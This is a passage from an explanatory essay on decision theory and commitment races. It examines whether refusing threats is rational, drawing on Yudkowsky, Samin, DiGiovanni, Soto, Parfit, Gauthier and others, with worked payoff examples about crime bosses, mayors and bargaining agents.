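This describes how a sensible agent would behave, but nobody has yet proved that such behaviour is rational. Yudkowsky has said that he was listing properties he thought a solution should have, and that he had no good way to derive one from first principles. Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, does not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game into a general decision theory, and is less confident that a good solution exists.

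### Stones with threats written on them

A demander might try to get around this by becoming an object that cannot respond to anything, as the hypnotised boss has done. He will carry out his threat whatever the mayor does, so standing up to him may seem as pointless as standing up to the weather. Samin imagines the extreme case of a stone with "Threat" written on it. He advises responding to the stone exactly as one would to a person making the same threat, even though the stone cannot notice the response, because people will throw more stones if targets give in to them.

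One objection is that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, or a charging animal that can't predict what the driver will do. But if drivers always swerve for boulders, anyone who wants the road to himself has a reason to appear equally unable to react.

Samin replied that the driver should ask why the boulder is there. If it came loose in the rain, the driver should swerve, since swerving will not bring more boulders down the hill. If someone turned himself into a boulder because he expected drivers to get out of the way, the driver should not swerve. This holds even if he expected only that people in general would give way and did not have this particular driver in mind. By the same reasoning, an officeholder should refuse a boss who has bound himself to blackmail whoever holds the office.

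The same distinction underlies the 2010 suggestion that the countess pay born fanatics but not people who had themselves made into fanatics. Under both proposals, the response depends on the demander's origins, not on whether he could still back down.

| What the target faces | Why it is there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A boulder that came loose in the rain | No one put it there | Get out of the way |
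| A fanatic who would threaten anyone and whom nobody shaped for the purpose | His character, whatever targets do | Pay |
| A landlord who will evict a tenant for not paying | He can let the flat to somebody else | Pay |
| A boss who had himself hypnotised | He expected mayors to pay | Refuse |
| A messenger with no authority to bargain | The sender expected the target to give in | Refuse |

The landlord example is Samin's. Eviction is in the landlord's interest, so in Schelling's terms he is giving a warning, and refusing to pay rent will not discourage him. The messenger example came up because businesses often send staff who cannot change an offer. One participant answered that the target should then treat the sender as the other party, since the sender is the one who stands to gain.

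A calculating boss can try to exploit the exception for unshaped demanders. Once a target is known to pay born fanatics, he will want to pass for one, and he can try to destroy any evidence that he visited a hypnotist. If the mayor cannot tell the two apart, the nine-to-one ratio from the previous section applies again. Refusing everyone deters would-be impostors but not real fanatics, so it is better only when there are more than nine would-be impostors for every real fanatic.

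The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about who can be deterred. Those who think refusal must come first hold that a boss who has already been to the hypnotist can no longer be deterred. Samin would still count the boss as deterrable, however long ago he went, if he would have stayed away had he correctly foreseen a refusal.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case depends mainly on the assumptions that demanders accurately predict the target's policy and that their predictions affect whether they make a threat.

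If the boss predicts her response poorly, refusing loses its advantage, even if he would have stayed away from a known refuser. He binds himself because he mistakenly believes she will pay, and she ends at -100. Her policy may still have been the best one given her prior, as long as such mistakes are rare enough. But if she is a refuser and the video arrives on election night, its arrival is evidence that he either predicted wrongly or did not base his decision on a prediction.

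The boss may also predict her perfectly and threaten her anyway. Assume that every other boss would exploit her if she made exceptions but leave her alone if she always refused. By the same arithmetic, she should refuse if she assigns a prior probability below one in ten to meeting a boss who threatens her regardless, and make exceptions if she assigns a higher one. Updateless agents with different priors can therefore choose opposite policies in the same game, each correctly given its own prior.

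Prediction also reintroduces a kind of order among commitments. In Kokotajlo's sense of "first", a mayor comes first if the boss foresees her refusal, even if she was born after he started to plan.

People who make threats can gain this advantage from the formula too. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, beating him would only bring her more trouble, so under standard game theory she should let it go. Under the updateless rule she should carry out the threat, provided that people seldom steal from someone like her. A crime boss could use the same reasoning to adopt a policy of threatening every mayor, because under his prior mayors usually pay, and keep to it when he meets one who never will.

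## The case that updateless agents still collide

Suppose a crime boss who threatens every mayor meets a mayor who refuses all threats. The mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, even though each followed the policy that looked best beforehand.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Martín Soto think updateless agents will still risk collisions like this. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, and Soto has studied updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski. Their objection would apply no matter who committed first, even if both sides chose their policies at the same instant.

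### Back to Chicken

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni considers two updateless agents that want different bargains. Each sees that if its demand depended on the other's, the other could gain by asking for more, so each chooses its demand independently. That puts them back in the game of Chicken, with both drivers choosing at the same time. Going straight is the better choice for a driver who is confident enough that the other will swerve, and the two drivers may start with different beliefs, so both may go straight.

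In the mayor's game, her choice depends on what she believes about *q*, the share of bosses who will threaten her whatever her policy is. If the rest predict her correctly, she loses 100*q* on average by refusing everyone and 10 by making exceptions, so refusing is better only if *q* is below 10 per cent. A mayor who thinks *q* is 5 per cent will therefore refuse everyone, while one who thinks it is 15 per cent will make exceptions.

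A boss can ignore her policy for strategic reasons, without being a fanatic. If he is known to study each mayor before he acts, mayors have a reason to refuse and he earns nothing, whereas being known to threaten them regardless gives them a reason to pay. Suppose he believes that 90 per cent of mayors refuse everyone. He would stay away only if he thought the figure was at least about 95 per cent, so he commits. Then he meets the mayor who thought *q* was 5 per cent. Both could still be right about the people they were likely to meet, because he expected to fail nine times in ten and she knew that she might meet a boss like him.

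Agents in identical positions can collide in the same way. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. Each can either ask for half but settle for whatever is left, or insist on 6.

| | Other claims modestly | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim modestly | 5 each | 4 for the modest agent, 6 for the other |
| Demand 6 | 6 for the demander, 4 for the other | Nothing for either |

Let *p* be the probability that the other agent is modest. Demanding 6 is worth 6*p* on average. A modest claim is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + *p*. Demanding 6 is better when *p* is above 80 per cent. An agent that puts *p* at 85 per cent expects 5.1 from demanding 6 and 4.85 from being modest, so it demands 6. If both agents put *p* at 85 per cent, both demand 6 and get nothing.

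DiGiovanni calls a judgement *ex ante* if it is based on what an agent knew when it chose its policy, and *ex post* if it is made once the facts are known. Conflict is always a mistake ex post, because some division would have left both sides better off, but the policies that led to it were not necessarily mistakes ex ante. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026) describes two AI systems bargaining, each able to bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may have locked in their demands before either finds out.

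The agents dividing 10 units would do better if they knew more about each other. If they knew that they had the same beliefs and reasoned the same way, they could not each plan to demand 6 while expecting the other to demand less. But they could still collide even if their beliefs were accurate. If each demands 6 at random one time in five, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, and both still get nothing in one meeting out of 25.

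Larger demands can require less confidence. Demanding 9 is a better choice than making a modest claim if *p* is above only 20 per cent, because a modest agent that meets someone demanding 9 gets 1, and so has little to lose by demanding 9 itself. This assumes that modest agents will accept 1, but many that would accept 4 might not. DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agent will accept a fair division, and evolution tends to produce a preference for symmetrical ones. But AI systems could differ greatly from people, and some might consider the risk of conflict worth taking.

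### Whether capable agents will agree

Even very capable agents may disagree about what division is fair, which makes bargaining harder for them than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, but each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Programs that can read each other's code can solve this by committing to cooperate only with a program that has made the same commitment. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni points out that this works because both sides already agree on the outcome they want, which is not the case when they are bargaining.

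Soto doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. A program that gets better at the board game Go can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, more intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a bit more than their share. Soto grants that cooperation might improve faster, but thinks that assumption needs an argument.

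A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are, which is close to Yudkowsky's rule for dividing $10. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and agrees that it would work if almost everyone followed it and had the same idea of fairness. Its defenders might say that capable agents will all come to make decisions the same way, so an agent that adopts the Fair Policy can infer that the others will adopt it too.

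DiGiovanni has several doubts about this. Agents may have to bargain over something important long before they are as capable as they could be, particularly if they are racing to commit. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may describe the situation differently, attend to different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. And there may be no single best bargaining method for them to converge on, because how well a method works depends on the other agents. An AI system that has mostly met modest agents could rightly learn from its experience to demand 6, while one that has mostly met stubborn agents could rightly learn to ask for less.

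The Fair Policy could also work without being universal if other agents adapted to it. But an agent that follows it refuses to adapt to unfair demands to avoid being exploited, and it can't rule out that others are refusing to adapt for the same reason. A commenter suggested that an agent might see from another's source code that a high demand would fail. DiGiovanni replied that an agent that commits to a high demand can equally hope that the other will read its code and ask for less.

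Competition might eliminate agents that bargain badly, but it is hard to say which ones those are. Soto compares an updateless agent that makes aggressive demands to a gambler who risks ruin to maximise expected wealth. More cautious gamblers tend to last longer, and so might agents that adapt to what they learn. But agents that always adapt might be exploited until they had little left. Soto isn't sure which effect would be stronger.

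Soto (2024) concludes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, are unlikely to converge on the same degree of updatelessness. Soto also puts the chance that they will coordinate easily from the start, without falling into commitment races, at less than 50 per cent. Yudkowsky is much more optimistic. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but doesn't think the usual arguments justify much confidence that they will.

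### Learning and bargaining power

Agents might avoid collisions by learning more about each other before they choose, but according to Soto, an agent can lose bargaining power by letting what it learns affect its decisions.

Soto illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. An agent that doesn't know the digit should want to be an agent that pays, for the same reason as with the coin. If it works out that the digit is odd and lets that affect its decision, it will keep its $100, but an agent that would do this gets nothing when the digit is even.

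The agent therefore has a reason not to let its decision depend on the digit, although knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere. In Soto's example, a quiz show host asks for it. If that were the only other use, the agent could work out the digit for the show and then forget it. But an agent usually can't foresee every situation in which a piece of information would help it or weaken its position.

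The same problem comes up in Chicken. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and goes straight only if the other swerves, will never crash. But anyone who knows this can go straight and win. Even thinking about the other driver carries some of this risk, because it roughly simulates what they will do. An agent might therefore commit after very little thought, for fear of finding a reason to give way. Soto points out that someone who has thought about commitment races for three seconds has little idea what they may have overlooked.

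An agent can't avoid the choice between learning and keeping its bargaining power by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Suppose the mayor reads a file on the boss before deciding whether to ignore it. If she would ignore it unless it showed that he couldn't back down, he can get her to pay by making sure that he can't. Her decision depends on what the file contains, so he can still influence her through it. If she would ignore the file whatever it contained, she is following a rule that she chose before reading it, when she had only her prior to base it on.

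Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness, which never requires an agent to avoid or fear information. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It would be better off ignorant only if another agent punished it specifically for knowing something, and that agent would have to give up some of its own value to do so.

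Soto agreed, and admitted that describing updateless agents as scared had caricatured them in places. An updateless agent may learn the information and still not act on it. But it has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, and no rule for choosing them is right whatever the agent believes. The mayors who put *q* at 5 and 15 per cent could both read the boss's whole file, and the first would still refuse and the second would still pay, because their priors led them to choose different policies. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information need not harm an updateless agent by the standard of its own prior, but two agents with different priors can still choose policies that collide.

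A commenter on Soto's essay repeated the argument that there is no "first", because an agent calculating its decision only discovers what it was always going to do. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result while it is still calculating. An agent may believe that if it stops thinking now and chooses to be aggressive, the other will foresee this and give way. It would then go first in the order of reasoning, but it would have thought less before choosing.

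Another commenter suggested a compromise, in which agents act on whatever they can work out by reasoning but remain updateless about what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would do badly in the game with the digit of pi, but the commenter doubted that such situations would be common. Soto thought that similar ones might be common in bargaining. An agent that follows this rule will give way if it works out that its opponent will insist, which gives opponents a reason to insist. Soto would adopt the compromise if everyone else were sure to do the same, but didn't expect them to.

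### Open-minded updatelessness

Agents make some bad commitments because they never thought of a possibility. In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a way for updateless agents to correct these commitments in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When an *open-minded* agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with had it known of that possibility. It then follows the best policy under that prior, as far as its past actions allow. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its original policy.

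Discovering a new possibility is different from ordinary learning. If the mayor finds out that the boss has been to a hypnotist, she has learned which of several known situations she is in, and an updateless mayor doesn't abandon her policy because of it. If it had never occurred to her that anyone could bind himself this way, her prior left out that possibility, and an open-minded mayor would go back and add it.

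Macé and colleagues explain the idea with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, -1 if she gives way, and -10 if they crash. A normal driver swerves if he predicts that she will go straight whatever he does. As long as she has only thought of normal drivers, going straight is her best policy, and she expects to get 0.

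Then Alice sees the other driver going straight. This shouldn't happen, so she realises that he might be "crazy", meaning that he would go straight whatever her policy was. If she had considered this at the start, she would have expected to lose 10 times the probability that he is crazy by going straight, and 1 by giving way. Refusing to give way is therefore better only if that probability is below 10 per cent, as in the mayor's game, where every loss is ten times as large. If Alice thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, her expected loss from going straight would have been 5, so she swerves.

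A normal driver can exploit this by going straight, because he predicts that seeing him do so will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. She loses 1 to a driver who would have swerved for a closed-minded opponent. She could avoid this by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather the agent follow the best policy and sometimes be exploited.

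Even so, an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded. For example, others might find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make the agent's commitment more effective.

The crazy driver may be rational. He could have unusual preferences or be acting on a principle of fairness that hasn't occurred to Alice. Open-mindedness helps most here. DiGiovanni accepts that it could keep an agent from being stuck with a demand merely because the agent had overlooked another impartial way to divide things, provided that the agent can follow such a policy and others believe it will.

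But the agents that demanded 6 out of 10 had already considered both modest and demanding opponents, so open-mindedness gives them no reason to revise the 85 per cent chance they gave to a modest one. Open-mindedness also doesn't ensure that agents who discover a new possibility will give it the same probability, because Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its revised prior. Alice put the chance of a crazy driver at one half, but another open-minded agent could put it at one in twenty and go straight.

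The forum's wiki entry, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes the approach as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by changing some probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. It also lists a defence that Demski published in August 2024. Soto thinks the approach can help identify which partial commitments are likely to be safe but doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. Other researchers are less sure that this is all it can do.

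### Whether a mistaken demander was irrational

DiGiovanni and Samin argued about this after DiGiovanni published CLR's research agenda in April 2026. Samin commented that smart agents using logical decision theories, the family that includes functional decision theory, would solve the problem straightforwardly, without a special account of bargaining. Samin cited an earlier essay, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which argues that if a target responds to threats in the right way, it isn't rational for anyone to commit to threatening it.

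DiGiovanni replied that this is true only ex post. Bob has no reason to threaten the target if he knows it has such a policy. But he has to choose before he knows, and he may expect a different one. His threat then turns out to be a mistake, although it may have been the best choice given what he believed.

Therefore, even if Samin's rule removes the profit from a threat, it may not prevent the threat. In the discussion of Samin's essay, a commenter gave the example of a rock with "$9" painted on it, which is in effect a fixed demand for $9 out of every $10. If the other player accepts the remaining $1, the rock gets $9. Another commenter noted that a player who accepts only some of the time can hold the rock's average to slightly less than $5. But the demand stays at $9, and whenever the player rejects it, neither side gets anything. Bob is like the rock if he has committed based on a wrong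 guess.

DiGiovanni also questioned whether functional decision theory, as usually defined, implies that an agent never gives in. Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail example supports this doubt, because their target pays if the blackmailer misjudges refusers more than one time in a thousand. A demander who knows that the target follows the theory would still need to know how often the target expects such mistakes.

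Samin's position is strongest when Bob could easily have found out what the target would do, for example by reading its code, because then his ignorance looks like carelessness. But like the crime boss, Bob may have had a reason to commit without looking, because a demander who adapts to what he finds gives targets a reason to refuse him. In the division of 10 units, committing without looking was a sensible gamble if at least four in five targets were modest. To show that Bob was irrational, Samin would have to show that Bob should have known that fewer were.

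## Whether refusing is still rational once the threat has been made

Whether or not Bob was foolish to make his threat, the target now has to decide whether to pay. Suppose that Bob is certain to carry out the threat, that nobody else will ever learn how the target responded, and that paying would be far less bad for the target than the threatened harm. If refusing is still rational in that position, a target that always acts rationally can refuse without having arranged anything beforehand. If refusing is irrational, such a target will pay, and demanders who foresee this will threaten it. To prevent that, it would need an arrangement, made before the threat, that stops it from paying.

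### The bomb and the coconut

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that refusing can be irrational even for someone who was right to become a refuser. He was examining the Self-interest Theory, on which the rational act is the one the agent expects to be best for himself. He imagined people who always act this way and are transparent, meaning they can't deceive anyone about their intentions.

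Among such people, someone can gain a lot by becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He can demand the largest share of anything that needs his cooperation, or threaten to destroy everyone unless they become his slaves. The defence is to become a *threat-ignorer*, Parfit's name for a refuser. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten someone he can see is a threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and suffer for it.

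In the case Parfit calls My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and makes the other work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless its owner regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must keep the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing. But the slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. The bomb's owner might still threaten him again, but that risk is small and the benefit is great and almost certain, so the change is rational.

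The slave's change works even though it comes after the threats have begun. The owner is bound to carry out any threat he makes, but he can still choose whether to make one, so he is a responsive demander. Parfit says the owner has "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change. If the owner had bound himself to keep making threats however the slave changed, the change would have come too late.

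In the sequel, by bad luck, the owner forgets for a moment that the former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut the other man has just picked. The former slave knows the threat is genuine, but he has made himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, so he keeps the coconut, and both die.

Parfit thinks that this refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for the refuser and better for no one. The man is "rationally irrational", since he acted on a belief that it was rational for him to acquire. Parfit means the case to refute the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then it is rational for him to do it. The advantage of holding a belief doesn't make it true. In a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit imagines a demon that rewards people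 for holding the false belief that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie.

Parfit also uses an example from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational too, particularly if the robber saw him take the drug and needed no further convincing.

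The coconut case is a better test of refusal, though. The robber gives up because the man won't open the safe, not because of the burnt manuscripts. But a demander leaves a refuser alone because of the refusal itself, and whether that refusal is rational is what's in dispute.

### From the policy to the act

In that essay, Parfit argues against David Gauthier, who held that an act can be rational because it belongs to a rational plan. Gauthier mainly wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements. When he turned to threats, he wrote mainly about the people who make them, but their position resembles a refuser's. Retaliating or refusing after deterrence has failed makes a person worse off. They do it anyway because being disposed to do it was supposed to prevent the situation from arising.

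Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts with two farmers who would each do better by harvesting together. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and he will retire to Florida after the harvest, so once the neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. If he will decide only by what he stands to gain from then on, he can't sincerely assure the neighbour that he will help. The neighbour can tell, so each harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that it must be rational for the farmer to keep his word, because giving his word and keeping it leaves him better off than never giving it.

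Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich donor will put a million dollars into someone's account at midnight if he believes that the person sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's misery but no lasting harm. By morning the money will either have arrived or not, so Kavka thinks that drinking the toxin is irrational. Yet many people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight, if that would convince the donor. Gauthier points out that deciding to drink it would earn the same million without the night on the couch. Similarly, a mayor who could simply decide to refuse would not need the hypnotist.

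In a 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires, so if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, saw no inconsistency. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and that the first can be right and the second wrong, although the first may unfortunately cause the second. This also answers the political scientist Frank Zagare (2023), who objects that theorists such as Schelling made it "rational to be irrational" and calls such theories logically inconsistent. It is not contradictory to call a disposition rational and the act it leads to irrational.

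Parfit adds that the policy doesn't strictly require the act. The disposition to retaliate keeps an attacker away, and the retaliation itself is only an unwelcome side effect. Lewis and Parfit seem to have the stronger argument about consistency, but they don't answer Gauthier's other complaint, that on their view a rational person has to outwit his own rationality to get what he wants.

### Gauthier's retreat

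By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn part of his defence of deterrence. If the neighbour helps with the harvest, the farmer is better off for having given his assurance, even after he keeps it. Someone whose threat has failed has learned that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out would only make things worse. Gauthier therefore proposed that a person should stand by a commitment only if doing so leaves him at least as well off as if he had never made it. Carrying out a single failed threat normally does not meet this condition.

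A policy can pass this test. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money by retaliating this time but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier mentions a policy of "threat resistance" only in passing, but the test applies easily to the mayor. If she would otherwise have paid every boss, refusing passes as long as her policy deters at least nine bosses for each one she has to refuse, the same ratio as before.

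But she now has to work this out with the video in front of her. A mayor who expected to deter fifty bosses, but has deterred two and expects no more, should pay. So should a mayor who will only ever meet this one boss, however good her policy looked beforehand. Gauthier also rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who had to carry them out. The benefits of the policy could not make up for such a loss, so a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. By the same reasoning, a rational person could not sincerely intend to refuse when refusing might be equally disastrous.

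Parfit thought that even this kind of test gave too much weight to past commitments. Suppose the man on the island would already have died if he had not become a threat-ignorer. He is then better off for having changed, even if the change kills him now, so under the test he should keep the coconut. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so that he will soon be free if he hands the coconut over. Parfit saw no reason for the man to die for a disposition merely because it once saved his life. Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to lose the disposition, and it is hard to see why he should still act on it.

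The objection also applies to a mayor in her last week in office who has already deterred nine bosses. Those nine will not come back if she pays the tenth. A narrower rule says that people should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits them. This rule would let her pay and let the islander give up the coconut, but it would also let the first farmer break his word as soon as his own crops were harvested.

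### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended keeping to a plan in a different way. A *resolute* chooser settles on a plan and carries it out, even if another action would later look better considered on its own. In the notes to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) denies that such a person acts against his own preferences. What someone prefers to do can depend on the plan he is following, and McClennen thinks it is rational to have such preferences where they are useful. A resolute mayor would want to refuse the boss, although she would still rather lose 10 than 100 if she compared only the outcomes.

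The alternative is to control one's own behavior with locks and threats. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) calls this second best, because such methods use up resources and freedom and work only partially. He counts it against the standard theory of rational choice that people who follow it have to rely on such methods.

How much this helps a refuser depends on what she gains from her plan. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the plan has to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when he carries it out. The farmer easily meets this condition because his neighbour has already helped him by the time he has to keep his word. But a mayor who only ever faces one boss, after he has committed himself to his threat, has gained nothing from her resolve by the time she has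 to act on it.

Allan Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), a comment on McClennen in *Philosophical Studies*, discusses a mistake that refusers could also make. If both drivers in a game of Chicken choose as if they were moving first and the other would see the choice and respond, each decides to go straight, and they crash. McClennen also thought this reasoning was foolish, so the example is not an objection to resolute choice. He had argued that the standard assumptions of game theory lead to this reasoning, and Gibbard was defending those assumptions.

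Gibbard's defence depends on the difference between two statements. A driver who believes that both players can work out what is rational may reasonably think, "If I am going to go straight, he expects me to." It doesn't follow that if the driver were to go straight, the other would have expected it. Gibbard compares this to someone who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but will be paid only if he marks the correct total on a test. He can be confident that whatever total he ends up marking will be correct, but he can't get $130 by marking $130.

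The mayor can make the same mistake if she refuses because she thinks "if I refuse, he will have foreseen it". If the boss has worked out how she decides, functional decision theorists would say that her decision does settle what he foresaw. But if he has only guessed from what mayors usually do, her decision doesn't settle his guess, and refusing in the hope that he foresaw it is like marking $130.

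### Ruin or one dollar

In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections to their theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of blackmail, a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and the blackmailer wants only $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, but not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else.

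Schwarz thinks it would be insane for the blackmailed man not to pay. The man would probably have escaped blackmail if he were the kind of person who refuses, but, as Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

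The best reply, from a commenter on the post, is that refusers rarely end up in this position. Suppose that ruin would cost the man $1 million and that the blackmailer mistakes one refuser in ten million for a payer. Among ten million refusers, one loses $1 million and the rest lose nothing. Ten million payers lose $10 million in total. Schwarz accepted that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average. But he preferred to judge a theory by how well people do in a given situation, however they got there, and by that standard the one ruined refuser should have paid. He said he couldn't prove this was the better test.

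The two sides also disagree less about the $1 case than they seem to. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the man should refuse only if the blackmailer misjudges refusers less than once in a million, because the harm is a million times the demand. If she misjudges them once in a thousand, he should pay under their theory too. The disagreement matters more in the mayor's game, where she should refuse even a demander who misjudges refusers one time in eleven.

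Another reply, quoted in the same discussion, is that the man can't be sure he is really being blackmailed. He might be the version of himself that the blackmailer is imagining while she decides whether to make the threat, and refusing would then prevent it. Schwarz answered that the man is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation, since a simulated victim might be just as sure that he is real, but very little if she relies on gossip.

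Schwarz also describes how pride could make people refuse threats without a new decision theory. Someone who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit will refuse even under causal decision theory. If paying would humiliate the mayor so much that it felt like losing a further 91, her total loss would be 101, and refusing would be better because she would lose only 100. Lewis had considered a similar point about implanted desires. He thought that if a new desire clashes with a person's other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

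### When a disposition can replace a lock

If Parfit is right, a mayor who decides rationally at every moment will pay when the video arrives, so she has to become a refuser before the boss threatens her. She doesn't necessarily need a hypnotist for this, because the boss cares whether she will refuse, not whether refusing would be rational. If he can see that she is too proud to pay, or that she holds a mistaken theory of rationality, he has the same reason to stay away as if she were physically unable to pay. She may have been like this since childhood, without ever making a commitment.

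The political scientist Steven Brams and a co-author doubted that a disposition would be enough. They objected that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if a precommitment guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat. A refuser's resolve could also fail when the threat arrives, but it can deter a threat without being certain to hold. The crime boss stays away if he thinks the chance of a refusal is at least about 95 per cent, and the baron stays away if he thinks it is at least about 9 per cent. If the mayor's resolve would hold 90 per cent of the time, the boss will still threaten her. The same resolve would protect the countess, because the baron has much more to lose. Precommitting to refuse is therefore most useful against demanders who lose little when they fail.

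It may also be hard to acquire the disposition on purpose. Parfit points out that people can't keep a belief if they remember adopting it only because it was useful. If the mayor thinks that paying is rational and has to believe otherwise in order to refuse, she may need a hypnotist after all, both to change her belief and to make her forget the visit. Gauthier would let her just decide to refuse, as long as the policy benefits her overall, but she has to decide before the threat. If she has no earlier commitment to honour, he thinks she should do whatever is best for her now. An updateless mayor can refuse without an earlier commitment, even if she had never thought about blackmail until the video arrived.

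None of this deters a boss who committed himself to his threat without finding out the mayor's disposition. On Parfit's view, she should then pay him if she can overcome the disposition that was supposed to protect her. An updateless mayor who judged, given her prior, that refusing everyone was the best policy would refuse him too, and lose 100.

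## Whether refusing has an advantage over demanding

The updateless mayor loses 100 only if she meets a boss who committed himself without finding out what she would do. If committing blindly usually loses money, few demanders will try it, and a target can refuse everyone at little risk. Sceptics reply that committing to demand and committing to refuse are symmetric, so any argument for doing one early is equally an argument for doing the other early.

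### When committing pays a demander

Suppose a boss will meet many mayors and must choose one policy for all of them. A share *y* of the mayors always yield. A share *e* are exception-makers, who yield only to committed demanders. The remaining share *r* are refusers.

A responsive boss threatens only the mayors he expects to yield. He gains 20 from each habitual yielder, so he earns 20*y* per mayor on average. A committed boss threatens everyone. He gains 20 from each yielder and each exception-maker and loses 1 on each refuser, so he earns 20(*y* + *e*) − *r*. Committing is better when 20*e* is greater than *r*. In the countess's game, a responsive baron earns 10*y* and a committed one earns 10(*y* + *e*) − 100*r*, so committing is better only when 10*e* is greater than 100*r*.

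Neither condition depends on the share of habitual yielders. Yielders make it profitable to threaten people, but they pay a responsive boss as readily as a committed one, so he gains nothing extra from them by committing. Committing can benefit him only if some mayors are exception-makers, however many others give in to everybody.

Suppose half the mayors always yield, 5 per cent make exceptions and 45 per cent refuse. A responsive boss earns 10 per mayor and a committed one earns 10.55, so committing is slightly better even though refusers outnumber exception-makers nine to one. If countesses divide the same way, a responsive baron earns 5 per countess and a committed one loses 39.5. Twenty refusers are needed to offset a crime boss's gain from one exception-maker, but a single refuser offsets a baron's gain from ten. Nearly all of this difference arises because the baron loses far more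 than the boss by carrying out a threat.

Refusers still won't pay a demander who vows to ignore his own predictions, so some defenders of refusal say he has adopted a bad method. But he makes his money from people who make exceptions to refusing, and a demander like a crime boss can withstand many failed demands.

The figures are less encouraging for targets. One mayor's policy has almost no effect on how many bosses commit, so making exceptions is at least as good for her as refusing, just as when she and a single boss choose without knowing each other's policies. If enough mayors refuse, bosses stop committing, which protects the exception-makers too. Only the refusers bear the burden of this protection, so each mayor would rather that others did the refusing. Updateless mayors who all reason alike could avoid this problem, since each would in effect be choosing for all of them, but a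 mixed population could not.

### What each side risks

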